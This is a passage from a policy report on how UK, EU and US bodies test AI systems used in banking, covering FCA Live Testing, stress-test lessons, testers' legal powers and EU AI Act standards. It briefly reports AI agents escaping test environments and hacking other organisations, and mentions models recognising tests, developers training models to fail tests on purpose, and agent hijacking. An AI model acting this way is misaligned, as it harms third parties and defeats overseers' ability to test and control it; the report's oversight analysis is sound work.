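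The risk may be small for now. In early April the Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but warned that this could change quickly. In the Bank and FCA's joint survey, published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). These firms may not represent the whole sector.

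The Insider also reports that Breeden raised the idea of AI stress tests in an October 2024 speech, well before the committee did. This supports the Bank's claim to have been thinking about the problem, but the Bank was still describing preparations 18 months after the speech.

A third type of exercise, the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, might come closest to what the committee wanted. It examines how banks, investors and other firms react to one another in a crisis, instead of testing each alone. The current one concerns private markets and includes a fall in the value of AI companies. The Bank has discussed making AI the subject of the next one but had not decided by late October, according to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Plans for the 2027 CORST are firmer, but it deals more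 with disrupted services than with the market shocks that worried the committee.

### Testing AI products with the FCA

The FCA's AI Live Testing, the voluntary scheme described earlier, does look at AI systems. Applications for the first group opened in July 2025, and the FCA planned to start work with the chosen firms that October. The second group of eight firms, which includes Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, is in both groups, so the scheme has accepted 14 firms in all. Their products include investment support, credit-score information, payments by AI agents, money-laundering detection and customer identity checks.

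GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes one participant's test in some detail. The company, which collects payments for businesses, built an AI agent that sets up a Direct Debit inside a chat. The agent answers questions and explains the offer, but the customer has to confirm the payment on a GoCardless page within the chat. In September the company used the system to collect a live donation for Trussell, the food bank charity.

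GoCardless concludes that payments from one bank account to another suit AI agents best, because a Direct Debit customer agrees an amount and a schedule in advance and can cancel at any time. This argument is reasonable, but GoCardless sells Direct Debit services, and a successful donation does not show how often the agent would make mistakes. A regulator could compare the agent with another firm's payment agent only after giving both the same tasks.

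### What firms and others asked the FCA for

Before starting the scheme, the FCA received 67 responses to its proposal. Only 15 came from firms it regulates. The rest came from consultancies, AI specialists, universities, civil society groups, technology suppliers and others, some of whom would gain business from more testing. One respondent, Advai, is now the FCA's technical partner in the scheme.

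Some respondents asked the FCA to develop standard performance benchmarks for AI in finance, along with anonymous data such as the range of results for similar uses. They argued that a benchmark "brokered" by a regulator would be credible. Their proposal is close to the sector benchmark this report examines, but the FCA did not say how many respondents supported it. Others suggested using standard evaluation methods when firms deal with AI suppliers, or linking the scheme to work by NIST and to AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework.

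A larger group wanted rigorous ways to test AI against unexpected inputs, changing markets and attacks. A few respondents said that firms usually test a model in a single setting, but increasingly connect models so that one acts on the output of another. They thought firms should test these connections too. Others wanted the FCA to look less at models and more at outcomes, such as which customers a lender accepts, and to encourage firms to monitor those outcomes for changes.

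Live Testing is too small to supply the anonymous ranges that respondents wanted. The second group has eight firms and at least five kinds of product. If two of the firms were testing payment agents, and one agent completed 91% of its tasks and the other 96%, the range would be 91% to 96%, and each firm could work out the other's score. The FCA would need many more firms with the same type of product, and a common set of tasks.

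So far, the FCA has pooled what it learned into examples of good and poor practice, published in October 2026. Some of them came from Live Testing, according to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, and that some assumed, without checking, that customers would understand what their AI wrote. One firm did test AI-revised replies to complaints on a sample of consumers, who found them clearer. A bank can use examples like these to decide what to test, but they don't include scores to compare its results against.

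Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep its work with firms in Live Testing separate from its supervision of them. A bank that finds its assistant sends some payments to the wrong people should tell the testers, but may hesitate if doing so could lead to an investigation. A few firms asked for a "safe harbour" that would give proportionate regulatory comfort to firms that shared their test results, including failures.

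However, complete separation would be hard to defend. If testers find that an assistant is sending customers' money to fraudsters, the regulator can't reasonably ignore it just because the finding came from a voluntary scheme. It would be better to agree in advance on what testers must report to the regulator. For example, they could report any fault that is currently harming customers and keep everything else confidential while the bank fixes it.

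CBEST differs in that supervisors know about the test and follow up on the repairs. Banks still have a reason to cooperate, since everyone expects skilled attackers to find something. But a benchmark that ranked banks would make each weakness more embarrassing, which would discourage banks from being candid.

### The proposal for standard tests of banks' AI models

Interest in an official test of the models themselves grew in spring 2026. At meetings in October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises lenders, had told banks that they did not monitor AI models often enough. In March 2026, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank proposed the test to the head of AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to Retail Banker International, she argued that firms and authorities assume banks have checked the models properly, but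 "we've not done that independent assessment".

Under Rees's proposal, banks would still do their own checks, and the independent test would serve as a "fail-safe".

Press accounts made the plan sound more advanced than it was. Retail Banker International reported that the government was looking to introduce a common testing regime, and The Global Treasurer called the AI Security Institute the "frontrunner" to run it. But the government was not exploring that role for the institute, which it described as focused on security research into the most advanced AI.

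By July the proposal had changed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which Rees wrote with Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, recommends a voluntary scheme led by the industry. An approved assessor would check an AI supplier against agreed standards, such as those for reliability, cybersecurity, transparency and data protection. Regulators could then accept the assessor's certificate as evidence that a bank had made basic checks on the supplier. The bank would remain responsible for how it used the model. The plan leaves room for regulators and the government to help standardise the scheme later.

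The UK government (2026) accepted the plan's recommendations to government, but this recommendation is mainly for industry. Rees and Dhawan will continue in their roles into 2027 to help carry out the plan, according to Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026).

Banks have a growing reason to want such a scheme. Suppliers' products made up 17% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. If 30 banks rent one model, a single thorough check could replace much of the work in 30 similar ones. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* welcomes the scheme for this reason, and adds that a certificate would help technology companies win business in finance. techUK is a trade association for technology companies, so its support is better evidence of demand from suppliers than of how well the scheme would protect customers.

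A certificate is also less informative than a benchmark. Two suppliers could both meet the standard for reliability even if one's model made three times as many mistakes as the other's. The scheme would help a bank choose between them only if assessors published comparable results.

Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said in November that countries, including China, needed to cooperate more on testing new AI models before and after their release. This testing would be much wider than what Rees proposed, and Bailey did not present it as a benchmark for banks.

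### Lessons from bank stress tests

The capital stress test is the best-known official test in finance. In the United States, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices. Large banks report what they own and whom they have lent to. The Federal Reserve then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses and remaining capital, and the result helps set how much capital the bank must hold.

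In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared rounds of these tests. For banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Different scenarios within the 2014 round also produced surprisingly similar patterns of losses across banks and types of loan. Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the tests had become more predictable and so arguably less informative, and suggested more varied scenarios.

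Results can change a lot from one test to the next and still be highly correlated. Suppose three banks lose £2 billion, £4 billion and £6 billion in one test, and £3 billion, £6 billion and £9 billion in the next. The correlation is perfect, even though every loss has risen by half. The second test shows that the new scenario is harsher, but it adds no information about which banks are weak. Banks can therefore complain that their capital requirements jump from year to year even though their relative positions hardly change.

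Predictable test results can be correct, because a bank's loans change slowly and a sound test should give similar results from year to year. But an AI assistant can change overnight when its supplier replaces the model, so a regulator should not assume that last year's ranking still holds.

If the order turned out to be stable, the regulator could test ten banks in full each year, in rotation, instead of all 30, and spend the time saved on light checks of the rest and on new kinds of failure. It would still need the anchor items and reference systems described earlier.

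Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the Federal Reserve's October 2025 proposal to publish its models (see the previous section), has argued that publication would lead banks to move into whatever assets the models treat too leniently. The Federal Reserve has kept the related capital requirements unchanged until 2027.

The Federal Reserve publishes its stress test scenarios but has kept back many details of the models it uses to score banks. Publishing the scenarios works partly because the Fed applies each one to a bank's position on an earlier date, so the bank can't rearrange its loans in response. A test of AI assistants would probably need the opposite arrangement, with a public scoring method and secret tasks. But the regulator could borrow the earlier date by requiring every bank to submit a fixed version of its assistant before it announces that round's new conditions, so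 that no bank could tune its assistant to them.

The Bank of England moved its main capital stress test from every year to every two years from 2025. That interval may suit loans, but it would be too long for AI assistants unless the regulator added lighter tests after major changes.

### Should a financial regulator do the testing?

A financial regulator knows what the system is for, which gives it an advantage over a general AI laboratory. A wrong overdraft fee, a missed complaint and a payment to a fraudster have different consequences, and the FCA already oversees how banks deal with all three. It can also compare test scores with complaints and refunds. The regulator does not need to employ a large team of attackers. In CBEST, the authority sets the rules and checks the scope, while specialist companies do most of the work.

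Regular testing may not need much new law to begin, at least with willing firms. According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs on 13 October that the regulator's priority was to use its existing powers fully and that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. It is unclear whether the existing powers would allow a compulsory test for every bank.

Rees mainly objects that general-purpose models are used far beyond finance, so no single sector's regulator should be responsible for examining them. The Adoption Plan makes a similar point about models that give advice on health, law and tax. If each regulator tested the same model, the supplier would face the repeated checks that the proposal was meant to reduce.

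A financial regulator also has less influence over the supplier than over the bank. The government designated four cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle, as critical third parties in July 2026, which put them under financial regulators' supervision for the first time. techUK thinks the regime could later extend to developers of the most advanced models.

When any official body tests AI systems, firms may treat a good score as approval, and a common test could push them towards similar systems. These risks may be greater with a financial regulator, because it can also fine the firms. A bank might reasonably choose the assistant most like those that did well in the last test, even if another design would suit its customers better.

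The strongest objection, that models are shared across sectors, applies to testing models but much less to testing the systems that banks build from them. Members of the AI Consortium, a group of experts that the Bank and the FCA convene, discussed this distinction in June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records that they stressed testing both the whole system and its parts, because suppliers can update models independently.

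A national or international body could therefore test widely used models, and the FCA could test how banks' assistants perform with their own data, payment limits and staff. The FCA would need the version number and date of each model test, because the result may not apply to the version the assistant now uses. It would also need a rule for cases where the model does well but the bank's system does badly. The bank should then have to fix the system, even if its supplier holds a certificate for the model.

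## Which public bodies can test AI models, and under what powers

Several public bodies already test AI models, mostly for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. They rarely measure what matters to a bank's customers. The European Commission can order a developer to give it access to a model, while American and British testers rely on developers' consent.

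| | European Commission | CAISI (US) | Classified cyber benchmark (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it may demand | Access to a general-purpose model, down to its weights | Nothing, since developers choose to take part | Nothing, since developers offer access for up to 30 days | Nothing, since developers choose to take part |
| What it tests | Compliance with the AI Act, and risks to the whole EU | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Hacking ability | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, loss of human oversight, and safeguards |
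| Who does the work | Its own staff or independent experts | Mainly its own staff | Security agencies, with the National Security Agency's director setting the threshold | Mainly its own researchers |
| What can follow from a bad result | A fine, or removal of the model from the EU market | No direct legal penalty | Extra scrutiny before release, if the developer agrees | No direct legal penalty |

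### The European Commission

The Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. These models can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products, so they include the kind that banks rent. The office may evaluate one for only two reasons. The first is to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. The second is to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. This investigative power would be a poor basis for testing every model once a year. Frequent errors about overdraft fees, for example, would probably not justify an evaluation.

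Once the office has a reason, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and the computers that host it. Testers can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Their access can match that of the developer's own employees.

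Access to a model's weights would solve several of the problems described earlier. Testers could run a fixed copy on their own computers, so the supplier couldn't update it during testing. They could also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, which they can't do if they can only send it questions and read its answers.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed for access. Without one, a developer could obstruct a test by answering slowly, even if it refused nothing. For example, a test with 500 tasks, five attempts per task and ten model calls per attempt requires 25,000 calls. At 50 calls a minute, the test takes a little over eight hours, but at one call a minute it takes more than 17 days.

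The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise the developer could study the questions and train its next model on them. With logging off, the testers would need to keep thorough records themselves, because the developer would have none of its own if it disputed the result.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider any evaluations they have already done for the Commission. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

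These rules could make skilled testers hard to find. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects developers of the riskiest models to use outside evaluators, so the most experienced evaluators are likely to have had a developer as a recent client. Most leading evaluators are also based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rules require the Commission to consider past contracts but do not ban everyone who has had one. The Commission will probably have to accept some people who have worked for the industry.

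After a bad test result, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

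The Commission has used the first stages of this process. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the AI Office sent on 29 August. One set went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies and covered their training data and copyright. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning proceedings against the two companies, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far, so it has not yet tested a model itself in either case.

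### From models to systems in the EU

In July 2026 the EU extended the AI Office's powers to some complete AI systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that the model's developer sells to the public. It also supervises systems within very large online platforms or search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff, and order the company to give access to its system and explain it.

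An EU bank's assistant would usually fall outside these powers because the bank and the model's developer are separate companies. Even if a bank built its own model, the office might not have authority over it, because the law leaves certain AI systems provided by financial institutions to national authorities. The EU's strongest model testers therefore have little authority over the systems that banks build.

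*Article 84* of the Act comes closer to what a sector benchmark would need. It requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would take on the testing tasks that EU law already gives to similar facilities for other products, and would advise the Commission and national authorities. EuroAccess' *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) describes a call for a €1.5 million pilot to work out what permanent facilities would require. Ideal-ist's text of the same title lists what the pilot had to deliver, including a validated set of test procedures and tools, and training material for national authorities.

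These facilities would help authorities check AI systems already on the market, which is much closer to testing a bank's live assistant than an evaluation under Article 92 is. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any yet. The pilot's budget would pay for designing a testing programme but not for running one.

The Commission also intends to support a European centre for evaluating models in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity but will not certify anything. By the end of 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Joint Research Centre are due to develop a secure platform where public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure can try out models for defensive security work. Participants will use their own tools, choose their own methods and pay their own costs, and the cybersecurity agency will combine the results. The results may well show which uses are promising, but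 they won't provide a benchmark, because a model with a higher score may just have faced an easier test.

### The United States

CAISI, the NIST centre whose agent-hijacking experiments were described earlier, is the main American body that tests AI models. It focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and developers take part voluntarily. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

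CAISI has a lot of experience, but it would be an unstable place to keep a benchmark. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI receives $10 million a year and has no permanent basis in law. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

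A benchmark needs someone to maintain the same reference systems, anchor items and records for years. If the staff leave or the records become secret, the agency may be able to test this year's models but not to compare them with last year's.

Supporters of CAISI's link to the White House told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Both could be right, so the link might improve the centre's funding while weakening its independence.

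A second American scheme measures only hacking ability. President Trump set it up in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order required the Treasury and two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to create a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

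The threshold works in the opposite way to a pass mark, because a model that scores above the NSA's line attracts more scrutiny.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the government had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities by its August deadline. The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

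The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps in the scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear which organisations should do which technical work.

The tests are voluntary, but the government can still act against a model. Earlier in 2026 it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* describes export restrictions that cut off foreign users from Anthropic and OpenAI models until the government withdrew the restrictions. A developer that feared a similar outcome might reasonably hesitate to volunteer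 a model for a secret test.

The restrictions would have been a sudden supplier failure for a British bank whose assistant ran on one of those models. A resilience test should include this case as well as the usual technical outage, because a blocked model might stay unavailable for weeks. The bank would need to switch to another model, and the old model's test scores would not apply to the new one.

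### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute also tests by agreement. Britain has no regulation comparable to the EU's AI Act, so the institute cannot order a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. The Associated Press reports that its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The Record calls it a reference point for governments that test the most advanced models, and reports that the EU's AI Office will join an evaluation network the institute coordinates.

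Developers have good reason to cooperate, because the institute's specialists look for weaknesses that the developer can fix before criminals find them. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse, or offer access too late for thorough testing. The institute therefore has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. This is probably workable while it mainly finds weaknesses and reports them privately. It would be harder if the institute published an annual ranking, because the developers at the bottom would have a reason to stop cooperating.

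### What could carry over to systems in use

Tests for dangerous abilities are designed to measure the most a model can do, sometimes with its safeguards removed, while a financial regulator needs to test a bank's assistant as the bank has set it up. CAISI could carry out another 40 assessments and still not know whether any bank's assistant makes a payment twice after an outage.

Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the study of agent reliability discussed earlier, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where a test that checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. A payment assistant could send the right sum to the right person after showing the customer somebody else's balance, so testers need to examine its steps as well as the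 final ledger.

Some of the institutes' existing work would still be useful, especially their expertise in attacking agents. The joint team from CAISI and the AI Security Institute found attacks far stronger than the known ones. If the institutes shared their methods with financial regulators' testers, each regulator would not need to build such a team from scratch. The institutes would have to choose carefully which methods to share, because some would work just as well against models outside finance.

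A regulator could also adapt the EU's access rules. An access order for a bank's assistant could specify the components that testers need, the deadline, the minimum speed and which logs must be turned off. Banks could copy these terms into their contracts with model suppliers, which would give testers access to the model even where the law doesn't. A large bank could perhaps insist on this, but a small lender would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

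Model test results could help a regulator decide where to look first. Suppose two banks' assistants are equally easy to trick, but one runs on a model that is very good at breaking into computers. That assistant may do more damage after a fraudster takes control of it, especially if the bank has connected it to internal systems. The regulator could test that assistant's connections more thoroughly. This works only if the institute shares its findings, and a bank can make little use of a classified score it is not allowed to see.

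### Who could run a regular programme

No existing body combines access to banks, skill in attacks and knowledge of payments. A government that wanted regular testing could assign it to one of five kinds of organisation.

| Possible tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Knowledge of the use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator, such as the FCA | Good for banks, poor for model suppliers | Would need outside attack specialists | Independent of the firms, but also enforces the rules on them | High | Regulators in different sectors may repeat work on the same model |
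| Central institute, such as the AI Security Institute | Models by agreement, but no authority over banks | High for models and attacks | Exposed to ministers and to developers that can withdraw | Low | One model test can serve every sector |
| Security agency | Close links with government and developers, but few with retail banking | High for attacks, low for customer service | Independent of the firms, but hard for outsiders to check | Low | High, because staff need clearance and secure premises |
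| Accredited private assessors | Whatever the law or the contract allows | Varies between companies | Weak if the tested firm chooses the assessor | Some can specialise | Falls mostly on the tested firms |
| Industry standards body | Members' consent | High for members' own products | Weak, because tested firms help to write the test | High | Members can share it |

Access is the hardest requirement to replace, because a regulator can hire skilled people but can't get the legal right to enter a bank's systems that way. This favours putting the sector regulator in charge, even if it does little of the testing. The security agency looks like the weakest candidate. It could supply information about real attackers, as threat-intelligence companies do in tests of banks' live systems, but intelligence work has nothing to do with testing whether an assistant handles complaints well.

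Staff for testing would most likely come from private assessors. The scheme in Britain's Financial Services AI Adoption Plan would rely on approved assessors, and the EU already relies on notified bodies, which are designated private or public organisations, to check many products. One problem is that companies often choose their own assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that such companies can limit the evaluators' access and stop using them.

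If an assessor charges a bank £100,000 for a test and expects to be asked back each year for five years, a harsh report puts £500,000 of future work at risk. Even an honest assessor might then give the bank the benefit of the doubt on every unclear answer, which could raise the score by a few points.

Under the EU's revised law, when a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside check before sale, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body. The provider pays for the check but does not control who gets the next contract. A financial regulator could do the same and rotate assessors so that none tests the same bank two years running.

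Rotation creates a problem because two assessors may score the same assistant differently, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did with one model in their pilot. The regulator could have every assessor test the same reference system before testing any bank. If one assessor gives that system 86% and another gives it 91% on the same tasks, the regulator should find out why before comparing the scores they give to banks.

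American states are also introducing outside checks, but on model developers. California's law on the most advanced AI lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. Ziosi (2026) presents this in *Trust but Verify* as a way to gather evidence before legislators settle on firmer rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits could give a bank more confidence in its supplier, but they won't produce a score for the bank's assistant, because the audit requirement applies to the developer.

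An industry body could probably start testing soonest, since it would not have to wait for legislation. Banks know how their AI assistants fail, and they could agree on common tasks in a few months if they wanted to. The American insurers' institute that crash-tests cars is an encouraging precedent, but insurers don't build cars, and they save money when cars are safer. A bank may have to refund customers after a wrong payment, so it wants an accurate test of the model it rents, but it has much less reason to want an accurate score published for its own assistant. An industry body might therefore test suppliers well but its own members poorly.

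If a team of four spent three weeks on each of 30 banks, at $2,000 per person per day, the work would take 1,800 person-days and cost $3.6 million, or $120,000 per bank, before any computing costs or repeat tests. That is more than a third of CAISI's annual budget but less than 5% of the British institute's. Testing ten sectors of the same size would cost $36 million, nearly half the British budget, and leave much less for work on dangerous abilities. It would be fairer to charge the tested firms, perhaps with a discount for small lenders.

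Testing shared models centrally would reduce the work by about a fifth if a quarter of the work on each bank concerns the model and the 30 banks rent only five models between them. Testing each model once would then save about 19 of the 90 team-weeks. The rest would remain, because every bank has its own data, payment limits and staff.

### Should one body write the test and mark it?

The executive order lets the NSA's director set the threshold for a covered frontier model. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the order also gives the director the final decision on which models meet it. The federation objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch mistakes, and whoever runs the programme will face the same complaint. The worry is reasonable, since expert reviewers missed many faults in SWE-bench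 Verified. If a classified benchmark has similar faults, a developer may never learn that its model was wrongly labelled.

One defence of the arrangement is that the tests must stay secret. A benchmark of hacking ability may contain working attacks that would help criminals if leaked. Developers who learned the questions could also train a model to fail them on purpose and avoid the extra scrutiny. Each additional organisation that sees the test increases the risk of a leak. The Congressional Research Service adds that government systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets.

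This is a good argument for limiting the number of people who see the test, but it does not show that only one agency can do the checking. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already work for the agencies concerned and have secure premises. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money. Because the window is only 30 days, the assessor would probably have to work alongside the agency instead of checking its results afterwards.

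The argument for secrecy is weaker for bank assistants. A leaked question about overdraft fees would be unusable in later tests but would put nobody in danger, and the sworn reviewers suggested earlier could check the few items that have to stay secret.

A financial regulator could therefore separate most of the jobs fairly easily. It could choose the tasks and set the pass mark in public, assign assessors to run the tests, and let a separate panel hear appeals from banks that think a task was faulty. The regulator would still decide what to do about a bank that failed, so it should fix the pass mark before it sees any scores. Otherwise it could move the mark to catch a bank it distrusted or to spare one it did not want to embarrass.

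## How a benchmark becomes a legal requirement

A benchmark binds banks only once someone attaches a consequence to the score, which officials, lawmakers and buyers can do in several ways.

### From a reference level to a rule

The mildest way for a regulator to adopt a benchmark is to put it in guidance. Suppose the FCA wrote that it expected payment assistants to complete at least 90% of the tasks in a common test. A bank that scored 86% would not be breaking the law, but it would need a good explanation if its customers lost money. The European Commission is using guidance to explain which AI systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* notes that the draft is not yet legally binding.

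A harmonised standard carries more weight. European standards bodies write this technical document at the Commission's request. Once it is published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm may comply in some other way and remains responsible for meeting the law itself. But a firm that chooses another way has to show that it complies, so most will probably follow the standard.

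Legislators can also write a number into the law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is easy to check from the training records, but it measures the computing used in training rather than what the model can do, and it goes out of date as training methods improve.

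A buyer can make a score a condition of a contract. For example, a border agency could refuse to buy face recognition software that rejects more than 0.5% of genuine travellers in NIST's test. The condition binds only companies that want the contract, but a large buyer can change a whole market.

A benchmark can become a requirement in practice without anyone writing a rule. A supervisor might ask every bank in the bottom quarter to explain its score, and by the next year banks would treat the cutoff for that quarter as a minimum. This is the quickest route and has the fewest safeguards, because nobody consults the banks on the cutoff and there is no formal decision to appeal. A regulator that publishes a benchmark should say whether its supervisors will use the scores this way.

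### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of ...", and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A bank's assistant would probably be covered if it assessed whether customers could have a loan, because the Act lists creditworthiness checks as a high-risk use, but probably not if it only answered questions and made payments, which are not on the list.

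The three qualities are close to functioning, resilience and security. The Commission's request to the standards bodies defines accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, which is broader than the share of correct predictions. Providers must choose their own measures, justify them in their technical documents, and report the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. In most cases they also check their own compliance. An authority can disagree later, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

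The Act does not define an "appropriate" level. EU product laws usually state the required result and leave the technical detail to standards, which has worked well enough for lifts and machinery. But according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the Commission's guide to product rules says legal requirements should be precise enough for authorities to apply even when no standard exists. Article 15 is arguably not that precise, since two competent testers could choose very different pass marks for the same loan assistant.

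Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This is the closest thing in EU law to a legal basis for the sector benchmark, but it is weak because the Commission only has to encourage this work, and *Lost in Vagueness* notes that the Act does not say who should create or maintain the benchmarks. A benchmark alone would also give firms no presumption of conformity, so it would matter most if a harmonised standard referred to it.

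For cybersecurity, compliance with one law can count as compliance with another. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, confirms that a high-risk product that meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also meets the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers that requirement (Council of the European Union, *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading*, 2026). This saves firms a second assessment, but a regulator would still want to know whether the first one tested for attacks aimed at AI, such as invoices doctored to mislead the system.

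### The missing standards and the new dates

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. A year later, only one harmonised standard was ready. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, and does not test how well an AI system performs.

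The Digital Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law, dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later. Rules for the listed uses, such as creditworthiness checks, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

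The standards bodies have reorganised their drafts. At the start of 2026, draft prEN 18229-2 was to cover accuracy and robustness. By July it covered transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project, and DIN gives the same date for accuracy. DIN's page for Part 2 still has the old title above a description of the new contents, so a reader who looks up the number from an older article could easily order the wrong document.

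The cybersecurity draft is further ahead. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May.

A benchmark would be most useful in the standards for accuracy and robustness, but these began as separate projects only 16 months before the first rules apply. The quality management standard took up to a year from the start of its comment period to publication. If the accuracy and robustness standards take as long, their drafts will have to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to be published in time for the first rules.

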